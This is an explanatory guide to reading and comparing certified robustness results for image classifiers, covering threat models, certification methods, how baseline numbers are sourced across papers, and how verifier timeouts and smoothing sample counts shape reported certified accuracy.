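# Comparing certified robustness results across papers

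## What a certified accuracy number says

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that studies classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the input slightly. It grew out of a weakness of neural networks. Most trained image classifiers can be made to misclassify a photograph they had classified correctly by a change too small for a person to notice, which produces what researchers call an adversarial example. Many defences against such images failed once someone designed a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof, computed separately for each image, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

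Papers in the field rank defences by the percentage of images in a standard test set for which that proof succeeds. Results tables usually list this percentage for each method at each size of change. Authors often copy the percentages for competing methods from earlier publications. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) object that the copied and new figures often rest on different proof programs and different amounts of computing time.

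### Perturbations, norms and radii

The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why the size of a change appears as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight brightness steps. A perturbation is a second list of the same length that the adversary adds to the first.

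A norm measures how large a perturbation is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an adversary changes one number by 0.3, another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. (Its ℓ1 norm, the plain sum of the changes, is 0.7; this norm is less common.)

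The radius is the size of the largest perturbation the adversary may make, measured in the chosen norm. Norm and radius together define the threat model, the set of perturbations that the proof has to cover. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the adversary shift every number in the image by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ2 radius limits the overall size of the change, which the adversary can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

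### Certified accuracy, and how a proof differs from surviving an attack

Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds at that radius. Both conditions are necessary because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. For a misclassified image, it proves only that the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius.

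*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a network with a clean accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means 8,500 correct answers, 7,320 of them with a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. Some of the other 1,180 images may have an adversarial example within the radius, and for others the answer may be stable but the proof method too weak to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of images whose correct answer survives every allowed perturbation.

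Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A researcher runs an attack on every test image and counts the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is usually called adversarial or empirical robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of the field, describes attack and verification as over-estimating and under-estimating the same quantity.

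The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy can be narrow or very wide. For a CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with a certified method called MTL-IBP, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is 64.41% and adversarial accuracy is 67.69%, so the true figure lies within a range of about three points. They also trained a network on adversarial examples alone, using the standard PGD method (projected gradient descent, an attack that increases the classifier's loss step by step). Its adversarial accuracy was 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero, since the proof program certified none of the first ten images within its time limit. The PGD network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has shown it. A table that lists 72.41% beside 64.41% compares an upper bound on one network's robust accuracy with a lower bound on the other's.

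### Three ways to obtain a certificate

**Bound propagation with a verifier** starts from the box of all images within the ℓ∞ radius and pushes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer, a procedure called interval bound propagation (IBP). Most of these networks alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Mao and colleagues give the toy example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum is then between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2, so y can never be negative.

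A second ReLU is enough to make the bounds loose. Let the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, be 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU still lies between 0 and 2, so the interval bounds put the margin between −1 and 3, and the proof fails. The margin actually never drops below 1, because one ReLU reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness around a given input, can show this by splitting the problem into cases. If both ReLU inputs are positive, the margin is 3 − 2x₁, which is at least 1. If only one is positive, the margin is again at least 1, because that input is at most 2. If neither is positive, the margin is 3. The margin is positive in every case, so the proof succeeds. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so verifiers run under a time limit and researchers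 train networks specially to make the quickly computed bounds tight.

**Lipschitz networks.** The designer of a Lipschitz network limits in advance how strongly it can amplify a change in the input. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its list of class scores never moves by more than L times the distance the input moves. With both distances in ℓ2, the margin between the top score and any other can shrink by at most √2·L times the size of the perturbation (the √2 arises because one score can fall while the other rises). *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats an answer as safe at radius ε if the margin over the runner-up exceeds √2·L·ε, which gives a certified radius of margin / (√2·L). Suppose a network with L = 1 scores "cat" at 0.62 and the runner-up "dog" at 0.30. The margin is 0.32 and the certified radius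 is 0.32 / 1.414 ≈ 0.226, or about 58/255, so the image counts as certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255. The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network. A large margin does not by itself make an answer robust. Brau and colleagues plot an unconstrained network whose margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network gets a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

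**Randomized smoothing** classifies an image by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, running an existing network on each copy and returning the class with the most votes. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a class that wins by a wide margin must also win for nearby images. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer is constant within the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Here p is a lower confidence bound on the top class's true share of the votes, which can only be estimated from a finite sample. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function; Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 because 97.7% of a bell curve lies below two standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote "cat", then at 99.9% confidence p is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.265 and R is about 0.63. The image is certified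 at radius 0.5 but not at 1.0, which would require a p of about 0.977. If p is no greater than one half, the procedure abstains and the image counts as uncertified.

### Datasets and the usual radii

Five image collections carry most of the published results.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 10% |
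| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, usually cropped | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Certified accuracy depends on the dataset as much as on the method. At a radius of 36/255, the same LipNeXt configuration reaches 73.2% on CIFAR-10, 44.1% on CIFAR-100, and 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, and only the number of classes is larger.

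Each family also has its usual radii. Papers on bound propagation mostly use ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. Papers on Lipschitz networks use ℓ2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14), 72/255 and 108/255. Smoothing papers also use ℓ2 radii, but usually larger, rounder ones such as 0.5 and 1.0. Many papers cover only some of the five datasets.

### Why different norms and radii have no common ranking

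On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% accuracy at a radius of 36/255 with LipNeXt. Seven years earlier, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% at a radius of 1.0, which is about seven times larger. A reader who overlooks the radii would rank LipNeXt higher, but its best figure at 1.0 is 22.4%. That figure comes from a second model, which Hu and colleagues trained separately for the larger radius and whose clean accuracy is 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the first.

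No correction factor can convert certified accuracy at one radius into certified accuracy at another, because the ranking of two methods can reverse between radii. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues, the larger LipNeXt network has higher certified accuracy than an older design called AOL at a radius of 36/255 (73.2% against 64.0%) but lower at 108/255 (43.3% against 49.0%). AOL trades clean accuracy (71.6% against 85.0%) for wider margins on the images it classifies correctly.

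Certified radii in different norms are hard to compare because the norms define differently shaped regions. The largest perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image by 2/255, so its ℓ2 norm is √3072 × 2/255, about 0.43 or 111/255. An ℓ2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover the ℓ∞ threat model. On ImageNet it needs about 3.0. Conversely, an ℓ2 adversary can concentrate the whole perturbation on one number, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, an eighteenth of the smallest one that Lipschitz papers usually report.

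These inequalities do permit a valid translation, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that used them to derive strong ℓ∞ certificates from Gaussian smoothing. But certified accuracy can fall sharply when a network was built for a different threat model. Translating LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 result to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lowers its certified accuracy from 73.2% to below 43.3%, its figure at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. The MTL-IBP network has 64.41% at the same ℓ∞ radius. Each network looks better in the threat model it was trained for.

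A radius of 0.5 is also ambiguous unless the norm is given. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for an older method that smooths with uniform noise, but that radius is measured in the ℓ1 norm. Every perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most 0.5 also has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, but the converse is false, so an ℓ1 certificate at this radius is a weaker guarantee than an ℓ2 one.

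### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates, meaning they never certify an image if an adversarial example exists within the radius. Smoothing gives probabilistic certificates, and Cohen and colleagues limit the chance of a false one to 0.1% per image, or an average of at most ten per 10,000 images. They therefore call their percentages "approximate" certified accuracy, but find the difference from a strict lower bound negligible at this setting.

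Hu and colleagues, who work on deterministic certification, argue that even a 0.1% chance of error rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. A tenth of a point hardly matters when ranking methods. The more important difference is that a Lipschitz certificate applies to the network the user runs, while a smoothing certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, which the user can only approximate with a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues concede that an adversary working just inside the certified radius can make this finite vote abstain at a high rate.

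"Deterministic" describes the theorem behind a certificate, but the code that implements the theorem can still contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that formal checking exposed flaws in the published code of a Lipschitz method called GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common routine for estimating the Lipschitz constant L also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L. Because the radius is calculated by dividing by L, the reported radius is then too large.

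### What has to accompany the number

A certified accuracy is ready for comparison once the reader also knows:

- the dataset, the number of test images certified and how the authors chose them;
- the norm, the radius and the pixel scale on which the authors measured the radius;
- the clean accuracy of the same trained model, and whether the other radii in the row come from that model or from separately trained ones;
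- the type of certificate, and for a probabilistic one the permitted error rate, the noise level σ and the treatment of abstentions;
- the verifier or certification code and its budget, in seconds or in noisy copies per image;
- the architecture and its size, the length of training and the effort spent on tuning;
- any pretrained network inside the defence, and any training data, real or generated, from outside the benchmark;
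- the number of training runs behind the figure and the spread between them;
- who produced it: the method's inventors, or the authors of the comparison, who may have retrained the method or only certified a released model again.

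## Tracing where each baseline number comes from

A baseline is a competing method's result that authors print beside their own. One row of a results table may hold a figure that the authors copied from another paper, and the next a figure that took them three days of computing. The two look the same unless the authors label them. Before comparing two rows, a reader needs to know who trained each network, who certified it and how the number got into the table.

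### Five ways into a table

| Source of the baseline | What it shares with the new method's result | Cost to the authors | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted from its own paper | Dataset, norm and radius; anything else only by luck | Reading time | The new method, if training recipes or verifiers have improved since; the baseline, if its inventors had more computing time |
| Quoted from a third paper | The same, if the third paper copied correctly | Even less reading time | Unclear until someone finds out who ran it; often a rival did |
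| Re-certified from a released model | Verifier, time limit and test images | Certification | Whichever method had the longer training and more tuning |
| Re-run with official code | Also training length and architecture, if the authors match them | Training and certification | Usually the new method, whose settings its authors know best |
| Reimplemented | Potentially everything, including data handling and optimiser | Programming, training and certification | The new method, if a bug or a missing setting weakens the baseline |

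Quoting baseline results is respectable when a paper states its rules for doing so. Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced AOL in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* and quoted the results for every competing Lipschitz network in their CIFAR tables. When a method had several variants, they used the one whose inventors reported results at large radii. They left a dash where they had no published figure for a radius, and put concurrent unpublished work in italics. The dashes matter for reading their conclusion that AOL matches or beats all other methods at medium and large radii, because only one of the six competitors on CIFAR-10 has a figure at 72/255 or 108/255.

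How much time re-certification saves over retraining depends on the network. In the run times that Mao and colleagues published, a Tiny ImageNet network trained with CROWN-IBP took about 56 hours to train and less than 4 to certify. (CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP training that adds tighter linear bounds in the early phase.) Their MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 10 hours to train and 75 to certify, so re-certifying it saves very little time.

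Authors who re-run a baseline control nearly every setting, and they tend to choose settings that suit their own method. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train IBP networks in far fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than was customary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method certified 34.42% on average after 160 epochs. They also trained CROWN-IBP for 160 epochs, and it certified 30.33%. Its published figure, from 2,000 epochs, is 33.38%. Their method therefore leads the re-run baseline by 4.1 points and the published one by 1.0.

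The choice of source reverses the ranking for another competing method. Networks built from "ℓ∞-distance neurons" have a published certified accuracy of 35.10% after 800 epochs, slightly above that of Shi and colleagues' method. When Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule to 160 epochs, the figure fell to 31.56%, below that of their own method. Readers can use the re-run figures to compare the methods on a short schedule and the quoted figures to compare the best published results. Shi and colleagues report both, with the quoted numbers in a separate block headed "Literature results" and footnotes on what each one includes.

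Mao and colleagues found that, in this field, even official code run with the published settings hardly ever reproduces the published numbers. They explain that the published figures are the best of several training runs with different random seeds, so a single re-run will usually fall somewhat short.

Reimplementing a baseline adds the risk of missing settings that the original paper leaves out. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, notes one such setting in a footnote. CROWN-IBP's main competitor was the IBP training method, which Gowal and colleagues published in 2018. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius but did not say so explicitly. Someone who rebuilt IBP from their paper alone would probably have trained at the test radius and obtained a different baseline.

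### Why authors quote, and the case for it

Mao and colleagues say that authors so often quote published results because re-running the methods takes so much computation, and their own run times support this. Training six certified methods once each on Tiny ImageNet took them about 13 days on a single graphics processor, and certifying the six networks took nearly another day. These times exclude all tuning and repeated runs. Older recipes need no less computation. Shi and colleagues estimate that the original 3,200-epoch schedule for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 takes about 100 processor-hours for one network. Other authors quote results because the method's inventors released neither code nor weights, so they would have to reimplement the method to re-run it.

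Convenience is not the only good reason to quote a baseline's published number. The method's inventors knew which settings mattered and wanted it to look good, so they had every reason to tune it well. Researchers who later compare their own method against it have the opposite incentive, or at best none. Quoting avoids relying on them to tune the baseline, and the CROWN-IBP example shows that this can make a difference of three points.

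However, an inventor only needs to beat the previous best result, and may stop tuning after that. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, which tuned every method, the re-run exceeded the quoted certified accuracy in 26 of 30 cases. So a quoted number is a lower bound on what a method can reach under its inventors' conditions, and a better recipe may improve the result.

For a new comparison, it makes sense to report both the quoted baseline figure and a re-run figure wherever re-running is practical. If the re-run figure is well below the quoted one, the authors who re-ran the baseline should explain why. The method's inventors may have published a lucky run, trained for more epochs or used a stronger verifier, but the re-run may also be bad.

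### A gain that comes from mixing sources

The worst comparison is between a re-run number for one method and a quoted number for another, and it is easy to make. Suppose an author wants to extend TAPS, a training method that computes interval bounds for the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest. The author retrains TAPS as a starting point but copies the number for the older CROWN-IBP from the literature.

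Mao and colleagues list quoted and re-run certified accuracies for both methods on Tiny ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The four possible pairings give four different answers:

| CROWN-IBP | TAPS | TAPS minus CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 17.93% (quoted) | 20.82% (quoted) | +2.89 |
| 17.93% (quoted) | 21.58% (re-run) | +3.65 |
| 22.14% (re-run) | 21.58% (re-run) | −0.56 |
| 22.14% (re-run) | 20.82% (quoted) | −1.32 |

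Only the third row compares the methods under one protocol, and there TAPS loses by 0.56 points. The mixed pairing in the second row shows TAPS ahead by 3.65 points instead. CROWN-IBP improved by 22.14 − 17.93 = 4.21 points when Mao and colleagues trained and certified it under their protocol. The mixed comparison leaves out that improvement, so the difference becomes −0.56 + 4.21 = 3.65. In general, the error equals the amount by which re-running the baseline would change its quoted result, which can't be known without the re-run.

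Quoting both numbers from other papers does not solve the problem either, because they may have been measured under different conditions. The errors would cancel if both methods gained equally from the common protocol, but TAPS gained only 0.76 points, so the quoted pair still shows a lead of 2.89 points.

The loss of 0.56 points is weak evidence because it comes from one training run per method. Over three runs, Mao and colleagues report averages of 21.69% for CROWN-IBP and 21.54% for TAPS, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.22, so the two methods are about level on this benchmark. The mixed comparison is still wrong, since it puts the TAPS average 3.61 points above the quoted CROWN-IBP figure.

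### How a number changes on its way

The 17.93% is hard to trace. Mao and colleagues attribute it to Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* made CROWN-IBP fast enough for datasets with many classes. But the best Tiny ImageNet result in that paper's main table is a verified error of 84.14%, which is a certified accuracy of 15.86%, and it comes from a large residual network. The seven-layer convolutional network, the type that Mao and colleagues use, reaches only 12.69%. Shi and colleagues later trained CROWN-IBP on a seven-layer network for 80 epochs and reached 17.19% in their better run. Perhaps the 17.93% comes from another paper that trained or certified the method again, but Mao and colleagues' table doesn't mention this. The re-run TAPS result would be a gain of 5.72 points over the 15.86% baseline, 8.89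 over 12.69%, 4.39 over 17.19% and 3.65 over 17.93%.

The benchmark gives the same source label to the other four CROWN-IBP figures it quotes. One of them, 33.38% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, matches the result from Xu and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues reported no certified image classifiers for MNIST or for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the other three figures match results that public rankings credit to the original 2019 CROWN-IBP paper. The label therefore covers results from at least two versions of the method. This makes little difference to the conclusions of Mao and colleagues, because they retrained everything, but anyone who reuses their literature column with its labels will repeat the same attributions.

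A baseline can also take different values because later authors disagree about which one is fair. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported 68.44% verified error, or 31.56% certified accuracy. The CROWN-IBP team wrote to them and learned that this network had received additional training on adversarial examples. Without that training, certified accuracy was 27.09% with a computationally intensive verifier and 26.48% with interval bounds alone. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* therefore treats 26.48% as the fair baseline. CROWN-IBP certified 33.06%, which is 6.6 points above that baseline but only 1.5 above the figure in the IBP paper.

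The people who proposed this correction also stood to gain from it, but they explained their reason and still showed the original number. Xu and colleagues avoided the disputed figure as "not easily reproducible" and used a third one, 29.19%, taken from the CROWN-IBP paper. Shi and colleagues returned to the original figure and explained the additional training in a footnote. A reader may therefore find three different numbers for "IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255" in three papers, even though none of them is a copying error.

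Different versions of a paper can cause similar confusion. The IBP paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and as a conference paper with a different title in 2019. Later papers quote the preprint's 31.56%, while a public ranking lists 32.04% under the conference title. The revision probably explains the difference. Searching for a number by its value is also unreliable. Shi and colleagues report 68.44% verified error twice, once as the quoted IBP result and once, by coincidence, as the result of their own shortened run of the ℓ∞-distance network.

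### Leaderboards

The ranking comes from the survey by Li and colleagues, whose website has two kinds of numbers. One is a benchmark, for which they ran more than 20 verification and training methods in a single toolbox. The other is a leaderboard of the highest certified accuracies reported in papers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best benchmark result is 51%, according to Mao and colleagues, while the leading deterministic method on the leaderboard has 63.78%. A citation of "the SoK figure" therefore has to specify whether it comes from the benchmark or the leaderboard.

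Each leaderboard entry consists of a rank, a paper title, the reported number, the type of certificate, the venue and sometimes a comment. There are no columns for clean accuracy, architecture, training length, verifier or time limit. For probabilistic certificates the maintainers require a confidence of at least 99.9%, but otherwise they take results as reported. What a user most needs to know is often in the comments:

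- The Tiny ImageNet ranking credits the IBP paper with 14.85%. The comment reveals that this number comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained IBP as a baseline for their own method. A table that copied it as the inventors' result would present a rival's run under their name.
- Several smoothing results, including those of Cohen and colleagues, are values that the maintainers read off a plot.
- One ℓ2 ranking has an entry of 69.79% in fourth place whose proof covers only the runner-up class and not all the wrong classes. By the usual definition this is not a certified accuracy at all.

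The ranks also depend on who submitted results. The Tiny ImageNet leaderboard has four entries, with Xu and colleagues third at 15.86%. It omits SABR, a method that appears in the CIFAR-10 rankings, although Mao and colleagues quote a published Tiny ImageNet figure of 20.46% for it. The leaderboard is useful for finding papers, but each number should be taken from the paper itself, along with the conditions under which it was obtained.

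### The record to keep for each number

Most of these slips become visible once every number has its own short record. The record for a quoted IBP baseline on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, taken from Shi and colleagues, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value as printed | 65.03% verified error, 51.06% clean error |
| Value after conversion | 34.97% certified accuracy, 48.94% clean accuracy |
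| Paper and version | Title, venue or preprint, and date of the version consulted |
| Table and row | Main CIFAR-10 results, 160 epochs, "Ours (best)", seven-layer network |
| Who ran it | The method's inventors |
| Number of runs | Best of five; the mean is 34.42% |
| Model and training | Convolutional network with batch normalisation after every layer, 160 epochs |
| Certification | Interval bounds only |
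| Code | Address of the repository and the commit, meaning the exact saved state of the code |
| Route | Read in the original, or copied from a named third paper |

Tracing a baseline number can require knowing its table row as well as its paper. Prach and Lampert report two certified accuracies at 36/255 for their small AOL network with the same loss settings: 62.0% in the main comparison and 62.6% in a table on the effect of those settings. A paper may also introduce several methods. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduces both MTL-IBP and CC-IBP. Mao and colleagues quote 26.09% on Tiny ImageNet for MTL-IBP, while the leaderboard lists the same paper with 26.39%, the result for CC-IBP. Neither number is wrong, but a record that names only the paper doesn't show which result it refers to.

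The choice of evaluation images is a setting that is easy to overlook. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* follows common practice by using the test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but the 10,000 validation images for Tiny ImageNet. A re-run that held back part of the training data, or certified only the first thousand images, would not match this setup.

The commit belongs in the record because the paper may not describe everything the code does. Mao and colleagues found faults in how several published implementations handle batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, and they doubt that anyone could discover these faults without reading the code closely. For a re-run or reimplemented baseline, the record should also include the commit of the comparing paper's code and the baseline settings tried for the comparison.

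A successful trace takes a few minutes. The LipNeXt paper's CIFAR-10 figures for AOL (clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255) match the row for the largest AOL network in Prach and Lampert's main table, so the record can name the model and mark the baseline as consistent with its original source. When a trace fails, as with the 17.93%, the entry should read "source not found" rather than give a plausible guess, which the next person to copy the number would take as fact.

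## Matching the certification procedure

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports two certified accuracies for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A fast method of computing bounds gives 51.35%, and a slow, exhaustive one gives 63.24%. The two figures are in separate tables, but both tables list a clean accuracy of 80.11% on the test images, which suggests that the figures belong to the same network. If so, the 12-point difference is due entirely to the certification method.

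### Incomplete and complete verification

An incomplete verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs and stops without a result if they are too loose to prove robustness. Interval bounds are the fastest to compute. CROWN, a common alternative, uses linear bounds, which are tighter but take longer. A complete verifier continues by splitting the problem into cases, as in the earlier example with two ReLUs, and with unlimited time it would decide every image. An image still undecided at the time limit counts as uncertified.

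The choice of certification procedure matters much more for some training methods than for others. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, then certified the networks with CROWN and attacked them. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the certified accuracy any verifier could prove.

| Training method | Certified with CROWN | Adversarial accuracy | Most that a better verifier could add |
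|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 |

Under CROWN, the two oldest methods have the highest certified accuracy and SABR has the lowest. SABR propagates interval bounds from a small box around an adversarial example, not from the whole ℓ∞ region. But no verifier could certify more than 57.82% for this CROWN-IBP network, while the published results with complete verification are 62.84% for SABR and 63.24% for MTL-IBP. Complete verification therefore ranks the newer methods first, provided the retrained networks resemble the originals. Both newer methods mix adversarial examples into training, which loosens the bounds from fast verifiers such as CROWN, so their certified accuracy depends more on using a complete verifier.

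The SABR row can also look like a failed reproduction. Kaulen and colleagues print their 46.29% beside the published 62.84%, with a footnote explaining that the published figure comes from complete verification. A reader who missed the footnote would conclude that retraining had lowered the result by 16.5 points.

At 8/255 the choice of verifier makes little difference. The published MTL-IBP network for that radius has a certified accuracy of 34.64% with incomplete verification and 35.44% with complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues checked whether networks trained with the same method ranked in the same order under both kinds of verification. For IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255 the orders were identical (a rank correlation of 1), but for ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. Comparisons based on incomplete verification are therefore much safer at the larger radius.

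### The timeout and the verifier's identity

A common time limit for verification is 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues tested how much of that time they needed. They tuned each training method to find its Pareto front, the configurations for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They then verified the networks on each front with αβ-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, and looked at how the fronts changed under shorter limits.

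On CIFAR-10, a 100-second limit per image was enough to recover most of the configurations on the fronts. At 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. The paper describes these savings as more than an order of magnitude, but they are six- to sevenfold. A tenfold saving would require every image to use up the full limit, and images that the verifier settles within 100 seconds take the same time under both limits. Tiny ImageNet required a 250-second limit, which cut the time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR.

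The totals also give a range for the share of images that run past 100 seconds. Each such image takes at least 100 seconds under the short limit, which saves at most 900 seconds on it. For the ten MTL-IBP networks, the share is therefore between about 4.4% and 7.5%. Certified accuracy drops only for the images that the verifier would have proved robust under the longer limit.

Longer limits still moved the fronts towards higher certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good configurations and long ones for final results. They also warn that short limits may favour smaller networks. However, they would like the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising timeouts to certify a few more images. Anyone who shares that aim should report verification time as a separate result. At 2/255, their MTL-IBP networks took an average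 of 47 seconds per image to verify, and their IBP networks took 7.

Giving a verifier more time can only add proofs. If two papers use the same verifier on similar hardware, and the method with the shorter time limit has the higher certified accuracy, it would still lead with the longer limit. If it has the lower certified accuracy, the comparison is undecided until someone runs it with the longer limit. Hardware affects the comparison because the limit is in seconds of real time. Kaulen and colleagues used H100 graphics processors, and an older card gets through far fewer cases in 1,000 seconds.

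Earlier papers on certified training mostly used two other complete verifiers, Oval and MN-BaB. Different verifiers can fail on different images, so we can't predict whether switching verifiers will raise or lower certified accuracy. A verifier's settings also affect the results. Kaulen and colleagues kept αβ-CROWN in its standard configuration because tuning it might have helped one training method more than another.

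### The sample count limits the radius

In randomized smoothing, N, the number of noisy copies per image, corresponds to the timeout. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess which class wins. They then draw N fresh copies, normally 100,000, to find p, a lower bound on that class's vote share. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

The best possible outcome is that all N copies vote for the same class. If the true share of that class is q, this happens with probability q^N. The lower bound is the value of q at which this probability equals α, the permitted failure probability. Solving q^N = α gives q = α^(1/N), so the largest radius that anyone can certify is

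R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

At the usual α of 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies N | α^(1/N) | Largest radius | at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The limit rises slowly with the number of copies, and reaching 4σ would take about 218,000. A better network would not raise the limit, since the formula already assumes a unanimous vote.

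The sample count can change a results table drastically. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) certifies a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, trained on noisy images as Cohen and colleagues proposed ("Gaussian training"). With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50.0%. With 100 copies it would be zero, because no image could get a radius above 0.38. The paper reports zero for this network at radius 1.0 for the same reason, since 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 0.95.

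Below the limit, a smaller N shortens each radius by a different amount. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, put the usual loss at about 20% for ten or a hundred times fewer copies. They approximate the radius as

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p − z√(p(1 − p)/N)),

where p is now the true vote share and z is about 3.09 for α = 0.001. Take the earlier image for which 90% of the copies vote "cat" at σ = 0.5. Its radius is 0.63 with 100,000 copies and about 0.56 with 1,000, a loss of 11%. An image with a unanimous vote drops from 1.91 to 1.23 and loses 35%. (The approximation breaks down for unanimous votes, so these two values come from the exact limit.) A low N therefore hurts most where a method has trained its network to near-certainty.

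### Failure probability and abstentions

The failure probability α has much less influence than N. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 at 100,000 copies increases the limit only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. Results with different values of α still hold with different levels of confidence, so a table comparing them should state both values.

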